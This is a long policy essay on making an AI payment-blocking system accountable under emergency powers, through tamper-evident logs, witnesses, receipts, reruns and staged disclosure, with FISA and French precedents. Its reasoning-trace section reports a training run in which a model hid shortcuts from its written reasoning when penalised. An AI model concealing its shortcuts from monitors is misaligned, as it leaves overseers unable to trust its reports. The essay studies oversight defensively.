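*ATI* took about 0.17 milliseconds for all its security checks on a request with one tool call, and *Proof of Execution* (2026), another prototype, added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

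The two figures for Beshane's log depend on whether the system waits for the record to reach the disk before acting. Acting first and writing the record in the background is fast, but a crash before the write finishes erases the evidence of an action that has already happened. Waiting for the write took 16 milliseconds. Beshane's system returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk.

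The longer delay would be trivial for the payment system, totaling 53 minutes of waiting over the month. The protected records of 200,000 blocks, at 512 bytes each, would fill about 100 megabytes, in addition to the two gigabytes for the full entries.

Logging every payment that the system examined and let through would be more demanding. When Beshane's log waited for the disk to save each entry, it handled about 242 entries a second, or 21 million a day. Adding processor threads made each request wait longer without raising that rate, because a single queue kept the entries in order. A national payment network could exceed that rate, and the Treasury would then have to save entries in batches.

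Zhang's prototype would be slow even with the blocks, because it reloads every earlier hash when it adds an entry. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The flaw is in the program rather than the method, since Crosby and Wallach handled 80 million events in 2009.

The researchers measured systems they built themselves, and most used a single machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues added only 38 events from real coding agents to their synthetic ones. Beshane rebuilt an earlier system because its released software did not reproduce the published performance figures. Even so, the payment system could tolerate a delay a hundred times longer than Beshane's 16 milliseconds.

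Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave a log unprotected, but few builders of agent systems have protected theirs. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act does not prescribe any cryptographic protection for the logs it requires.

### When the government runs the log

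Most of these designs protect an honest operator from someone else. Zhang's log guards against a misbehaving AI agent, but a person with full control of the computer could stop the program and rebuild the tree. Beshane does not consider an attacker who replaces the code, keys and logs together. The Treasury could do that in an emergency, because it owns the servers, holds the signing key and can give orders to the staff who run both.

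Digital signatures offer little protection if the Treasury itself rewrites the log, because it can sign the new version too. The Treasury signs each root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the root came from the Treasury. Nian and colleagues do rank signed records at the top of their four-level scale of integrity, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection.

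It could also keep two logs that differ only in one score. The log it shows to a court contains the true score of 0.83, and the log it shows to the congressional committee contains 0.97. Each log has its own root with a genuine Treasury signature. All the inclusion and consistency proofs succeed within each log, so the court and the committee would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

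Bindschaedler and colleagues created a second version of a log at each of ten positions to test whether it would be detected. Comparison with a published root exposed the second version every time, while hash chains and Merkle trees alone never did. The experiment was small, but the result follows from the design because both versions are internally valid.

The timing of publication matters a great deal. If the committee receives its first root after the emergency, the Treasury has had a month to prepare a convenient version of the log. The Treasury can no longer change the tenant's entry for either the committee or the court if both receive the same root at four o'clock on the ninth night.

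A government may also change during an emergency. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that relying on a trusted operator means trusting "whoever will control the operator in the future". Officials who set up an accurate log cannot promise that their successors will keep it accurate.

### Witnesses

The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses co-sign the log's roots. Each witness remembers the last root it accepted. When the Treasury sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. *Building a transparent keyserver* quotes Valsorda's explanation that users can then rely on the co-signatures unless enough witnesses collude with the operator. A witness also exposes an operator that restores an old copy of the log and discards recent entries, because the witness holds a later root.

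Suppose Congress names seven witnesses and tells courts, committees and banks to accept a root only if five have signed it. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the Treasury would need ten signatures from seven witnesses, so at least three would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. In general, if there are n witnesses and q must sign, the Treasury has to corrupt at least 2q − n of them.

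Requiring six signatures instead of five would raise that number from three to five, but it would also reduce the number of witnesses who could hold up the log by going offline or refusing to sign from three to two. During an emergency, a missed root should probably trigger an inquiry before it shuts down the payment system, because a power cut could take several witnesses offline at once.

Every hour, a witness receives a root and at most 19 other hashes, runs a short calculation and returns a signature. It sees no payments or intelligence, so it does not need a security clearance.

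Several kinds of institution could check the log for alterations. A federal court could order officials to explain a failed proof, though a president might try to limit its role by challenging the law that gave it the job. The Government Accountability Office already audits the executive for Congress and has technical staff. But both depend on Congress for their budgets, and a Congress loyal to the president could underfund them.

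Opposition parties have the strongest motive to look for tampering. They also have a motive to invent it, but they could not forge the evidence, because proof that the Treasury kept two logs consists of two conflicting roots signed with the Treasury's key, which they do not have. The worst an opposition party could do is refuse to sign, and one refusal out of seven would change nothing. If it obtained two such roots, it could convince even people who distrusted it, and the Treasury could only reply that someone had stolen its key.

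Foreign witnesses, such as another country's audit office or a university abroad, are harder for the government to pressure. US emergency powers include control of communications facilities, so a president might be able to cut off every domestic witness at once. A foreign witness would still have its copy of the last root. The government might object to giving another country any information about a secret programme, and the objection has some merit, because the size of the log reveals how many payments the system is blocking. The Treasury could add blank entries to disguise that number.

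A mixture of witnesses would be safest, since a president who could pressure a domestic auditor might have no influence over a university in another country. Congress would have to choose the witnesses before an emergency and give them the Treasury's public key through a separate channel. Beshane's verification software never relies on a key that arrives with the log, because a forger could supply both.

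### Public blockchains

The Treasury could instead post each root on a public blockchain, where everyone would see the same one. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independently run computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single participant can easily rewrite it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare this with other ways of publishing roots, including transparency logs and timestamping services, which sign a hash together with the time. They argue that only a blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. That is an advantage for companies whose AI agents meet for the first time, but it matters less here because Congress can name the witnesses in the law that allows the AI system. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed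 on an auditor.

Price hardly affects the choice. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 postings on a test network and projected the fees from assumed prices. Posting a root after every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of it. At those prices, the Treasury's 720 hourly roots would cost about $5,000 on the main network and less than $2 on the secondary one.

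The cheaper networks often rely on one operator to order transactions, and a government might pressure that operator to delay a posting. Users can bypass the operator by submitting to the main network for a higher fee. An official could also post late, and only someone watching for the posting would notice.

A blockchain like the one in this design stores the roots without checking the log behind them. Anyone can check the log, but nobody is required to, whereas a named witness must check it every hour, and a court or auditor can demand an explanation when a proof fails. A small group of witnesses is therefore better for emergency powers, with a blockchain as a backup in case the government silences them. Congress could also print the day's last root in the Congressional Record, since its 64 characters would fit on one line.

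If the government destroys the log, the roots held by witnesses or on a blockchain would still prove that it had existed, but nobody could reconstruct its 200,000 entries from them. Someone outside the Treasury therefore needs a copy of the entries, which could stay encrypted until a reviewer has authority to open them.

### False entries

With enough honest witnesses, a reviewer can be confident that entry 54,217 has not changed since four o'clock on the ninth night. But every proof would still succeed if the software had recorded a score of 0.97 at 3.12 when the real score was 0.83. Zhang's system records what an agent reports having done. It checks the format of the report, but not whether the action took place. Beshane likewise warns that a signature on a record does not prove that a model or policy ran as described.

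A fixed history makes lying harder because officials have to lie before they know which entries will matter. The tenant did not object until day 12, so to disguise that one mistake, the Treasury would have had to inflate scores across the log in advance. A reviewer who ran the same model on a sample of the stored payment data might then notice that the scores were too high. Leaving a payment out of the log would be simpler, since neither kind of proof can show that an entry was never made.

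## Missing entries and unreliable explanations

Suppose the Treasury's system blocks a payment and makes no log entry. The hashes and roots are still consistent, the witnesses still sign every hour, and a reviewer who samples entries at random cannot find the missing one. Leaving out an entry is the easiest way to defeat a tamper-evident log. Entries also go missing by accident, when a server crashes or when nobody realised that a step needed recording.

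A complete log can still mislead a reviewer, because it may include the system's own mistaken explanation of why it blocked a payment.

### Logging before acting

The most direct way to guard against missing entries is to make the log entry a condition of the action. The system writes the entry, the log returns a signed receipt, and the bank stops the payment only once it has the receipt.

In rough outline, when Beshane's prototype waits for the disk, it numbers its records consecutively and stops if it cannot write one. Carrying on would leave a gap in the numbers that someone would later have to hide or reject. After a restart, the software checks that the numbers still run from zero without a break. If the same request arrives twice, it returns the original decision and adds no second record. That would have kept the log's count at one for block 54,217, the tenant's rent, where the system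 sent the block command twice because the first attempt timed out.

These guarantees cover only requests that pass through the software. Beshane excludes cases where someone bypasses the software, as a Treasury official could by telephoning a bank and asking it to stop a payment. The law would therefore have to bind the bank as well as the Treasury.

A period with no log entries is also ambiguous. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that one of their measures of completeness cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that a log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of an agent's work, and they regard the problem as unsolved. The payment system could make an entry every minute even when it had blocked nothing, so that a missing entry would suggest a fault or that someone had switched the log off. This would not reveal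 the omission of a single block from a minute in which the system recorded many others.

### Receipts for the people affected

A receipt is more useful if the person affected has a copy. Beshane's receipts are signed and tie each request to a numbered record, so anyone who keeps one can demand that record and an inclusion proof for it. If the tenant had a receipt for block 54,217 and the Treasury could not produce the entry, the tenant would have signed evidence that the log had accepted it. The hourly roots alone can't provide this evidence, because an operator can drop an entry made at 3.12 before the four o'clock root covers it.

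Not everyone has to check. If the Treasury drops k entries and each payer independently has a probability p of checking, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

- Chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 100 entries are dropped and 1% of payers check their receipts, the chance of finding at least one omission is 63%. If 5% check, it is more than 99%. If only one entry is dropped, the chance of finding it is the chance that the affected payer checks, so receipts protect much better against widespread omission than against a single targeted one.

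Someone whose blocked payment was never logged would not get a receipt. Congress could require banks to give customers a receipt for every payment they stop under the order, so that a customer with a stopped payment and no receipt would have evidence of a missing entry. But an immediate receipt could warn the foreign network, so banks might have to delay some receipts until secrecy was no longer needed.

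### Comparing the log with the banks' records

Banks keep their own records of the payments they stop. Suppose that they report 200,340 blocks for the month, while the log holds 200,000. A reviewer matches the two lists by payment reference and finds every logged block in the banks' list, which leaves 340 blocks without an entry. The reviewer then asks the banks about each one. The answers might look like this:

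| Explanation | Blocks | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A bank counted a repeated command as a second block | 212 | Correct the bank's total |
| A bank's own sanctions filter stopped the payment, and staff filed it under the wrong order | 105 | Move it to the right file |
| The bank acted on a Treasury command that has no log entry | 23 | Ask the Treasury to explain |

The log would then cover 200,000 of 200,023 real blocks, or 99.99%, but the 23 missing entries may not be a random sample. They were probably lost by accident if they all date from the ten minutes before a server crashed. If the missing blocks all hit one newspaper's accounts, they would matter more than almost anything in the log.

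Matching individual payments is essential because equal totals can hide errors. The banks' list and the log could both total 200,000 even if the banks' list contained 50 blocks missing from the log and the log contained 50 commands that the banks never carried out.

The banks must also compile their records independently. If a bank builds its monthly report from the Treasury's confirmation messages, a block without a message will be missing from both lists.

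A missing entry is hard to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical signal to the text each AI agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method attributed text to the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. A blocked payment contains no AI-written text, so the reviewer would have to rely on the bank's file and what Treasury staff remembered.

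Some AI actions leave no record with an outsider. Unlike a system that blocks people's payments, one that searches their messages does not need a bank to carry out its commands, and those people have no missed rent payment to alert them.

### The FBI's unrecorded searches

American surveillance law provides an example of this problem, although it involved a search filter rather than AI, and a standing law rather than an emergency power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including messages they exchange with Americans. FBI staff may search the collected messages for a particular American, but the FBI must record each search term that identifies an American. Since April 2024, the law has also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve these searches beforehand, staff to write down their reasons,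 and the Justice Department to audit every search.

One FBI system had an "advanced filter function" that let a user select a case file or a foreign target's account, pick a name from a list of people in contact with the target, and read that person's communications. The FBI did not treat this as a search. The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024 but did not conclude until February 2025 that each selection was a new search. The FBI switched the tool off, but according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the department did not have the historical data to determine whether those searches had followed the rules.

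The official statistics were incomplete too. The government reported 5,518 FBI searches for Americans in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* notes that these figures exclude the filter searches, so nobody knows the real totals. The article calls for Congress to require warrants for such searches, but the court's opinion supports its claim about the missing data.

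Auditors could not make up for missing entries, because they could check only searches that were on file. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) put compliance at 98.6% across about 9,089 searches, all of which the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. As a sensible further check, Justice Department lawyers sampled searches with the opposite label and found that the FBI had mislabelled 66 of them, or 0.6%.

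The problem seems to have continued. In March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion, which is still classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on newspaper reports, adds that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) says the government missed the legal deadline in September for declassifying the opinion. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued for its release.

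The FBI had a working system for recording searches, but its records were incomplete because it did not count the filter as a search. The Treasury could make the same mistake with the word "block". If the law required an entry for every blocked payment and the system "held" a payment for 25 days pending review, officials might sincerely believe that no entry was required. Congress should therefore define the duty to record an action by the action's effect on people, so that any step that stops or delays a payment needs an entry, whatever the step is called in the software.

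For searches, the nearest equivalent to the banks' records would come from the database. An office outside the FBI could count each time someone opened a message and compare that count with the recorded searches. Messages opened without a matching search would have exposed the filter much earlier.

The court's opinion also describes a smaller gap. An automated alert in an FBI system marked certain items as empty, which could delay their deletion, and the FBI later could not tell which markings had come from the alerts. The court thought the harm was probably slight. But if a Treasury log did not show whether the AI system or an official had ordered each block, a reviewer could not even count the AI actions.

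### Presuming that unlogged actions are unauthorised

Congress could give the Treasury a strong reason to avoid gaps by presuming that any unlogged action was unauthorised. In the payment case, the banks would have to release the 23 unlogged payments unless the Treasury proved that the order covered them and explained why the entries were missing. To challenge a block, a payer would need only a bank statement and the absence of a log entry, and would not have to dispute classified intelligence. Officials would also no longer gain by leaving a questionable block out of the log.

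The rule would do the most harm in the kind of emergency the power exists for. An attack on power stations might also bring down the log's servers. If no block could take effect without an entry, a six-hour outage would let through the payments the system would otherwise block, about 1,670 at its average rate, including any that paid for the next attack. The network would also have a new reason to attack the log, since disabling it would release the network's money.

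A second log in another city would make a complete outage less likely. Congress could also let blocks take effect provisionally. Beshane's receipts show whether a record has reached the disk, so banks could enforce a block with an unconfirmed receipt for, say, 24 hours. The block would then lapse unless the Treasury had supplied a full entry, marked as late.

Officials might be tempted to claim an outage whenever they wanted to act off the record. The seven witnesses could help check such a claim, because they expect a new root from the log every hour and would know if one hadn't arrived. If all seven had received their roots on time that night, the claim would be hard to believe.

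Under the FBI's rules, staff may skip prior approval for a search that could help avert a threat to life, but they must still write down their reasons. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes three searches in which staff used this exception without giving sufficient reasons, and the Justice Department counted all three as violations. An emergency AI law could follow this precedent and let a system act without human approval but still require a log entry.

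Strict record-keeping can also discourage legitimate work. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General they worried that staff had stopped running searches they should run, and some FBI employees blamed "audit fatigue". This objection is weaker for an AI system that logs its actions automatically, but it still applies to the officials who must explain changes to the system's settings.

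### What a reasoning trace can show

Suppose the entry for block 54,217 is present and includes this reasoning trace: "Recipient resembles a person in intelligence report 212. Payment fits the network's pattern. Block." The model may have left out something that influenced the decision, or included something that did not, so a reviewer who takes the trace as the reason for the block could be mistaken.

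Training can make traces less reliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

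A well-meaning government could cause the same problem. Suppose a committee complains about traces containing the words "weak match, blocking anyway", and the Treasury retrains the system until such sentences disappear. The system might then block just as many weak matches while producing traces that look more respectable. To avoid this, the Treasury would have to correct the system for wrongful blocks without penalising the wording of its traces.

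The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models' written reasoning now shows less of what they do.

Traces are still worth keeping because an incriminating one is informative. If a trace lists the payer's religion as a ground for suspicion, a reviewer has an excellent reason to investigate, though a trace that omits religion is very little evidence that it played no part.

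### Rerunning the decision

A reviewer can learn more by testing what the system does. The simplest test is to rerun the stored model on the stored inputs. If the log shows a match score of 0.97 for the tenant's payment and the rerun produces 0.83, either the entry is false or something has changed since that night.

For this test, the Treasury must preserve the model, its settings and instructions, and all the data the system saw, including its search results. Recording the name "Model 3.2" is not enough if the supplier has since withdrawn that model, so the contract would have to give a working copy to the Treasury or an independent custodian. The Treasury also needs a snapshot of the account history from the ninth night, because the live database will have changed by the time anyone reviews the block. If each snapshot took up one megabyte, all 200,000 would take up 200 gigabytes, which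 is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since the government would be keeping months of bank records on people it had wrongly blocked.

Many AI models choose partly at random among possible outputs, and small differences in hardware can also change a result. A reviewer may therefore have to run the same case a hundred times. If the system blocks the payment in 60 runs and allows it in 40, the reviewer cannot confirm that the original entry was accurate, but has learned that whether the tenant's rent went through depended largely on chance. Even a perfect match shows only that the model produces this result from these inputs, not why it does so or whether the inputs were true.

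### Changing one input

To find out what made the difference, the reviewer can change one input at a time and see whether the decision changes. For the tenant's payment, the results might be:

| Change to the stored inputs | Match score | Decision at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | Block |
| Time moved from 3.12 to 15.12 | 0.83 | Block |
| Intelligence report 212 removed | 0.82 | Block |
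| Recipient's surname replaced with a common American one | 0.58 | Allow |

The trace cites the intelligence report, but the system blocked the payment because of the surname and would have done so without the report. A reviewer with only the trace would have missed this reason, which is the sort a court would want to know about.

The test needs everything that a rerun needs, plus a reviewer who can guess which inputs to change. It can miss a cause when either of two inputs would have been enough to produce the result. If the surname and the account history would each have triggered the block, changing only one has no effect, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing inputs in pairs helps, but ten inputs make 45 pairs to test.

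Related inputs cause a similar difficulty. The system might infer the recipient's nationality from a surname, an address and a pattern of transfers abroad, so replacing only the surname would understate how much nationality mattered. Replacing all three could create a customer unlike any real one, and the system's response may then reveal little about how it treats real people.

### Comparing similar cases

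The reviewer can also look for similar payments that the system treated differently. Suppose the records include 2,000 ordinary rent payments of about the same size, half of them to recipients whose surnames are common in the network's home country. The system blocked 40 payments in that half and four in the other. Unless something else explains the tenfold difference, the system was treating a surname as grounds for suspicion.

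This test doesn't require a working copy of the model, so it remains possible after the supplier withdraws the model. It does require records of the payments that the system allowed. An agency that records only its positive decisions can't make the comparison. For its most sensitive searches, the FBI recorded the requests that its deputy director approved but not those he refused, so it could not give the Inspector General any figures on refusals or examples of them. The Treasury could keep records of a random sample of allowed payments if storing all of them was too demanding.

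Two payments that look alike in the log may differ in ways that matter, perhaps because of classified intelligence about one recipient. The results also describe a group, so they could show that the system was biased against certain surnames without showing that the bias caused the tenant's block. The reviewer would need the changed-input test to show that.

None of these tests can explain why official B approved a threshold of 0.80. Only official B can do that.

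### A new administrative record

Caputo argues that because of AI, courts need a new kind of record when they review agency decisions. The argument begins in 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Since then, government has needed specialists for problems that judges and legislators have trouble following. In response, the law came to require records, reasons and disclosure, and over time these requirements became a burden. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. In Caputo's view, judges increasingly focused on whether agencies had followed procedure because the substance of the decisions was hard for them to assess.

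The dossier that Caputo proposes for each AI system would become part of this record, and the audits that earn an agency deference would have to meet set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency could often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions, which would help with a system that makes 200,000 blocks in a month. An evaluation can also measure what a system does without relying on any reasoning trace being true.

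The dossier would help with reruns only if the agency kept each version of the model as well as its description. The agency would still need the log. An evaluation might show that the system is right 99% of the time, but the tenant needs to know whether it was right about one payment, and a reviewer needs the stored inputs to check that.

Caputo also proposes requiring a formal process for any update to an AI system that amounts to changing the rule the system applies. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would probably qualify, since it allowed the system to block payments it had previously let through. But a process lasting months is useless for a 30-day programme. In an emergency, the Treasury might instead have to notify Congress at once, and the change would expire after a few days unless someone outside the Treasury confirmed it.

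Missing entries are the most serious problem with deferring to audits. The FBI could cite 98.6% compliance across thousands of searches, while an unknown number of other searches had no record at all. A court that deferred to such a figure would reward the FBI for the quality of the records it happened to keep. Before deferring to an audit of the payment system, a court would need to know whether anyone had compared the log with the banks' records.

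## What is published, when, and what stays secret

Even a complete and unaltered log is of little use to the public if the Treasury never releases it. But the Treasury would have legitimate reasons not to publish every entry at once. Doing so would show the foreign network which of its accounts the government had found, and would put the tenant's name on what looks like a list of people who pay for attacks. Much of the log is less sensitive, though, and most secrets matter less with time, so Congress could require the Treasury to release different parts of the log on different dates.

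### A release schedule for the payment case

The table sets out one possible schedule, with illustrative intervals.

| Release | Timing | Recipients | What they learn about block 54,217, the tenant's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments (the log's roots) | Every hour | Everyone | Nothing yet, but the Treasury can no longer change the entry unnoticed |
| Counts | Every week, three days in arrears | Everyone | It was one of about 47,000 blocks that week |
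| Redacted entries | Six months after the programme ends | Everyone | The system blocked a payment of $1,000 to $2,500 on day 9 without human approval, and an official released it on day 26 as a false match |
| Full entries | Within days to a cleared body; after 15 years to the public | Security-cleared reviewers, then everyone | Everything, including intelligence report 212 |

The Treasury has no good reason to delay the commitments, since a root reveals nothing about the payments beneath it.

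Publishing counts of blocked payments could help the network a little. An hourly count might show it within minutes whether a new way of disguising payments had worked. A weekly total published three days late would reveal much less, because the network already knows which of its own payments failed to arrive. Detailed breakdowns are riskier. If the Treasury reported three blocks at a small-town bank, local people might guess whose payments they were, so the Treasury could withhold any figure below ten. The counts should include objections, releases and changes to the threshold as well as blocks. If false matches doubled after day 8, a committee could then ask about the new threshold while the system was still running.

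Even redacted entries could expose the people the system had blocked. Removing the tenant's name would not be enough, because a landlord who was missing $1,840 on the ninth could recognise the payment. Publishing a range instead of the exact amount would help. To let readers check the redacted entry against the original root, the system would have to hash each field separately, adding a different random number to each. The Treasury could then publish some fields and only the hashes of the rest. The system would have to record the range as its own field from the start, because readers can check only data that went into the original hash.

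Match scores are harder to release. If the Treasury still used the same model six months later, the network could learn from thousands of scores how to stay below 0.80. The Treasury might reasonably withhold the scores until it had replaced the model, provided the cleared reviewers had them.

### Release unless a court objects

Congress could let the Treasury publish the entries once an official judged it safe, or it could set a publication date and require the Treasury to get a judge's approval to postpone particular entries. If nobody acts, the log stays secret under the first rule and is published on the set date under the second.

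American judges seal many surveillance orders for a limited time so that suspects don't find out about them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, who observed that courts often forget the orders they have sealed, so temporary seals become permanent. To get such an order opened, a member of the public would have to discover that it existed, confirm that the seal had expired and ask the right courthouse for it.

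If entries were released by default, the Treasury would have to justify each one it wanted to withhold. Judges would probably grant most of these requests, since they tend to defer to the government on national security. But the public could learn how many entries the Treasury had withheld, and each postponement could expire after a year.

The main argument against this default is that disclosure is irreversible. If an official wrongly withholds an entry, a court can release it later, but nobody can take back an informant's name once it is published. The schedule reduces this danger by removing the most sensitive fields from the six-month release. Full entries could, by default, go to cleared reviewers early and to everyone else much later.

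Guaranteed release also gives officials a reason to keep decisions off the record, though they may do this even without a publication rule. According to American Oversight, which is suing over the matter, the White House Counsel's Office told staff in April 2026 not to preserve text messages except in narrow circumstances. In the payment case, officials might agree by telephone to lower the threshold and record only a bland reason.

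Officials could not hide the change to the threshold, because the system would log it automatically. Congress might protect frank advice by delaying the release of officials' discussions for several years while publishing the decisions much sooner. Some discussions would still go unrecorded, so a reviewer would have to question the people involved.

### Proving that officials followed the rules

Some facts about a secret decision can become public before the decision does. Frankle and his colleagues at MIT designed a system that does this for orders under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which lets law enforcement agencies obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American agencies, covering 57,392 accounts, but the public knew this only because Google chose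 to publish the figures.

Smith had proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each order, giving details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues replaced the sheet with a public ledger that nobody can edit. It works as follows:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to the request, with a proof that the request matches a judge's order.
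3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, the court publishes the order, and anyone can check it against the judge's original commitment.

The proofs are zero-knowledge arguments, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, an agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one the judge approved, without showing the address. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this design, the forged orders would not have matched any judge's commitment.

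A proof that pointed to one order would still reveal which judge had approved the request and when, which could alert a criminal gang in a district with few orders. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one.

### Adding up secret numbers

The design also lets courts compute totals without telling one another their own figures. Each judge splits a number into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there are only three appeals courts, and that Judge A has issued seven orders and Judge B five. Each judge picks two random shares from 0 to 999, then chooses a third so that the last three digits of the shares' sum give the true number.

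| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 412 | 935 | 660 | 2,007 | 007 |
| Judge B | 208 | 871 | 926 | 2,005 | 005 |
| Both judges | 620 | 1,806 | 1,586 | 4,012 | 012 |

Each court adds up its own column and announces only the result. Together, the three results give the total number of orders the judges issued, which is 12. Court 1 can learn nothing about either judge from the 412 and 208 it has seen, and even two courts working together could not recover a judge's number from their shares.

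In the payment case, banks could use this method to publish the total number of payments they blocked without any bank revealing its own figure to competitors. The public could then compare the banks' total with the Treasury's.

### Tests and limits

Frankle and colleagues tested the system on a computer with 16 processor cores, using randomly generated figures and running each judge as a separate process. With 12 appeals courts computing the total, the system added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, not counting the time judges would need to send their shares. When all the judges computed the total jointly, 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. Answering questions such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders for Google's data took much longer, up to tens of minutes in the larger tests.

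A zero-knowledge argument took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and about a third of a second or less to check. The Treasury could create one for each blocked payment to show that it had scored at least 0.80. The researchers built proofs only of equality, but they note that comparisons such as "less than" are possible. If each proof took two minutes, about ten computers like the researchers' could keep up with one blocked payment every 13 seconds.

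These proofs would not show that the score was right or that 0.80 was a sensible threshold. The design also depends on judges posting their orders honestly, and an agency and a company that colluded could keep their dealings off the ledger. The design relies on trial judges to notice the missing entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence, but few blocked payments would reach a trial.

No court took part in the tests, and there is no good evidence that any court has adopted the system since. In *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018), Smith called the system a "proof of concept" and hoped court administrators would embrace it. MIT's project summary describes the tests but no use by a court.

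### Splitting the key among trustees

A document can stay unpublished after its statutory release date, as the surveillance court's overdue 2026 opinion shows. In the payment case, Congress could store an encrypted copy of the full log outside the Treasury and divide the decryption key among several trustees, who could open the copy without the Treasury's help.

Suppose there are five trustees and any three can recover the key. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve but two do not. A real key is enormous, but the method works the same way for a key of 42. The system picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and calculates a share for each trustee x:

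- Share = the remainder when 42 + 15x + 8x² is divided by 97

Trustees 1 to 5 receive the shares 65, 7, 62, 36 and 26. The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236 and taking the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two trustees learn nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 96 fits their shares equally well.

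Any three trustees could collude to open the log early, and the cryptography would leave no trace of it. Requiring four would make this harder, but would also make the key easier to lose. The table assumes that each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing its share before the release date.

| Trustees needed | Colluders who could open the log early | Lost shares that would lock it for good | Chance of losing the key |
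|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

Three of five looks like the best compromise, but the real risk is higher than 0.1% because losses may not be independent. A president who controlled three trustees could order them to withhold their shares, with the same effect as losing all three. The trustees should therefore answer to different institutions, such as a federal court, the Government Accountability Office, each party's leaders on a congressional committee, and the Treasury's inspector general. A foreign university could witness the log's roots but would be a poor trustee, because its share could help reveal American intelligence.

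Using a new key each day would limit the damage from collusion or loss to one day's entries. The trustees could also rehearse by opening a dummy entry, to find any faulty share before the release date. Once the real entries were opened, anyone with access could check them against the roots the witnesses had signed.

### France's running figures, 2015 to 2017

France published counts during an emergency, though without cryptography or AI. The government declared a state of emergency after terrorists attacked Paris on 13 November 2015. A 1955 law then let the interior minister and prefects, who represent the state in each department, order searches and house arrests without a judge's prior approval. Parliament had to pass a law to extend an emergency beyond 12 days.

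Parliament used the first extension to add Article 4-1, which required the government to inform both chambers "without delay" of its emergency measures and allowed them to demand further information. The law committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, also obtained the powers of a committee of inquiry for six months, which let it question officials under oath and inspect documents. It assigned this work to two members, one from the majority and one from the opposition. From July 2016, officials had to send parliament a copy of every emergency decision.

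The committee published statistics every week, and later every two weeks. The figures below come from the one-year review in *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence* (Raimbourg and Poisson, 2016), an Assemblée nationale document on the first three months, and the Assemblée's *Bilan statistique de l'état d'urgence* (2017).

| Period | Searches | House arrests |
|---|---|---|
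| First week | 890 | Nearly 160 |
| First three months | 3,320 | 358 |
| To 25 May 2016 | About 3,750 | – |
| To 30 June 2017 | About 4,500 ordered | 62 people still under house arrest, for 266 days on average |

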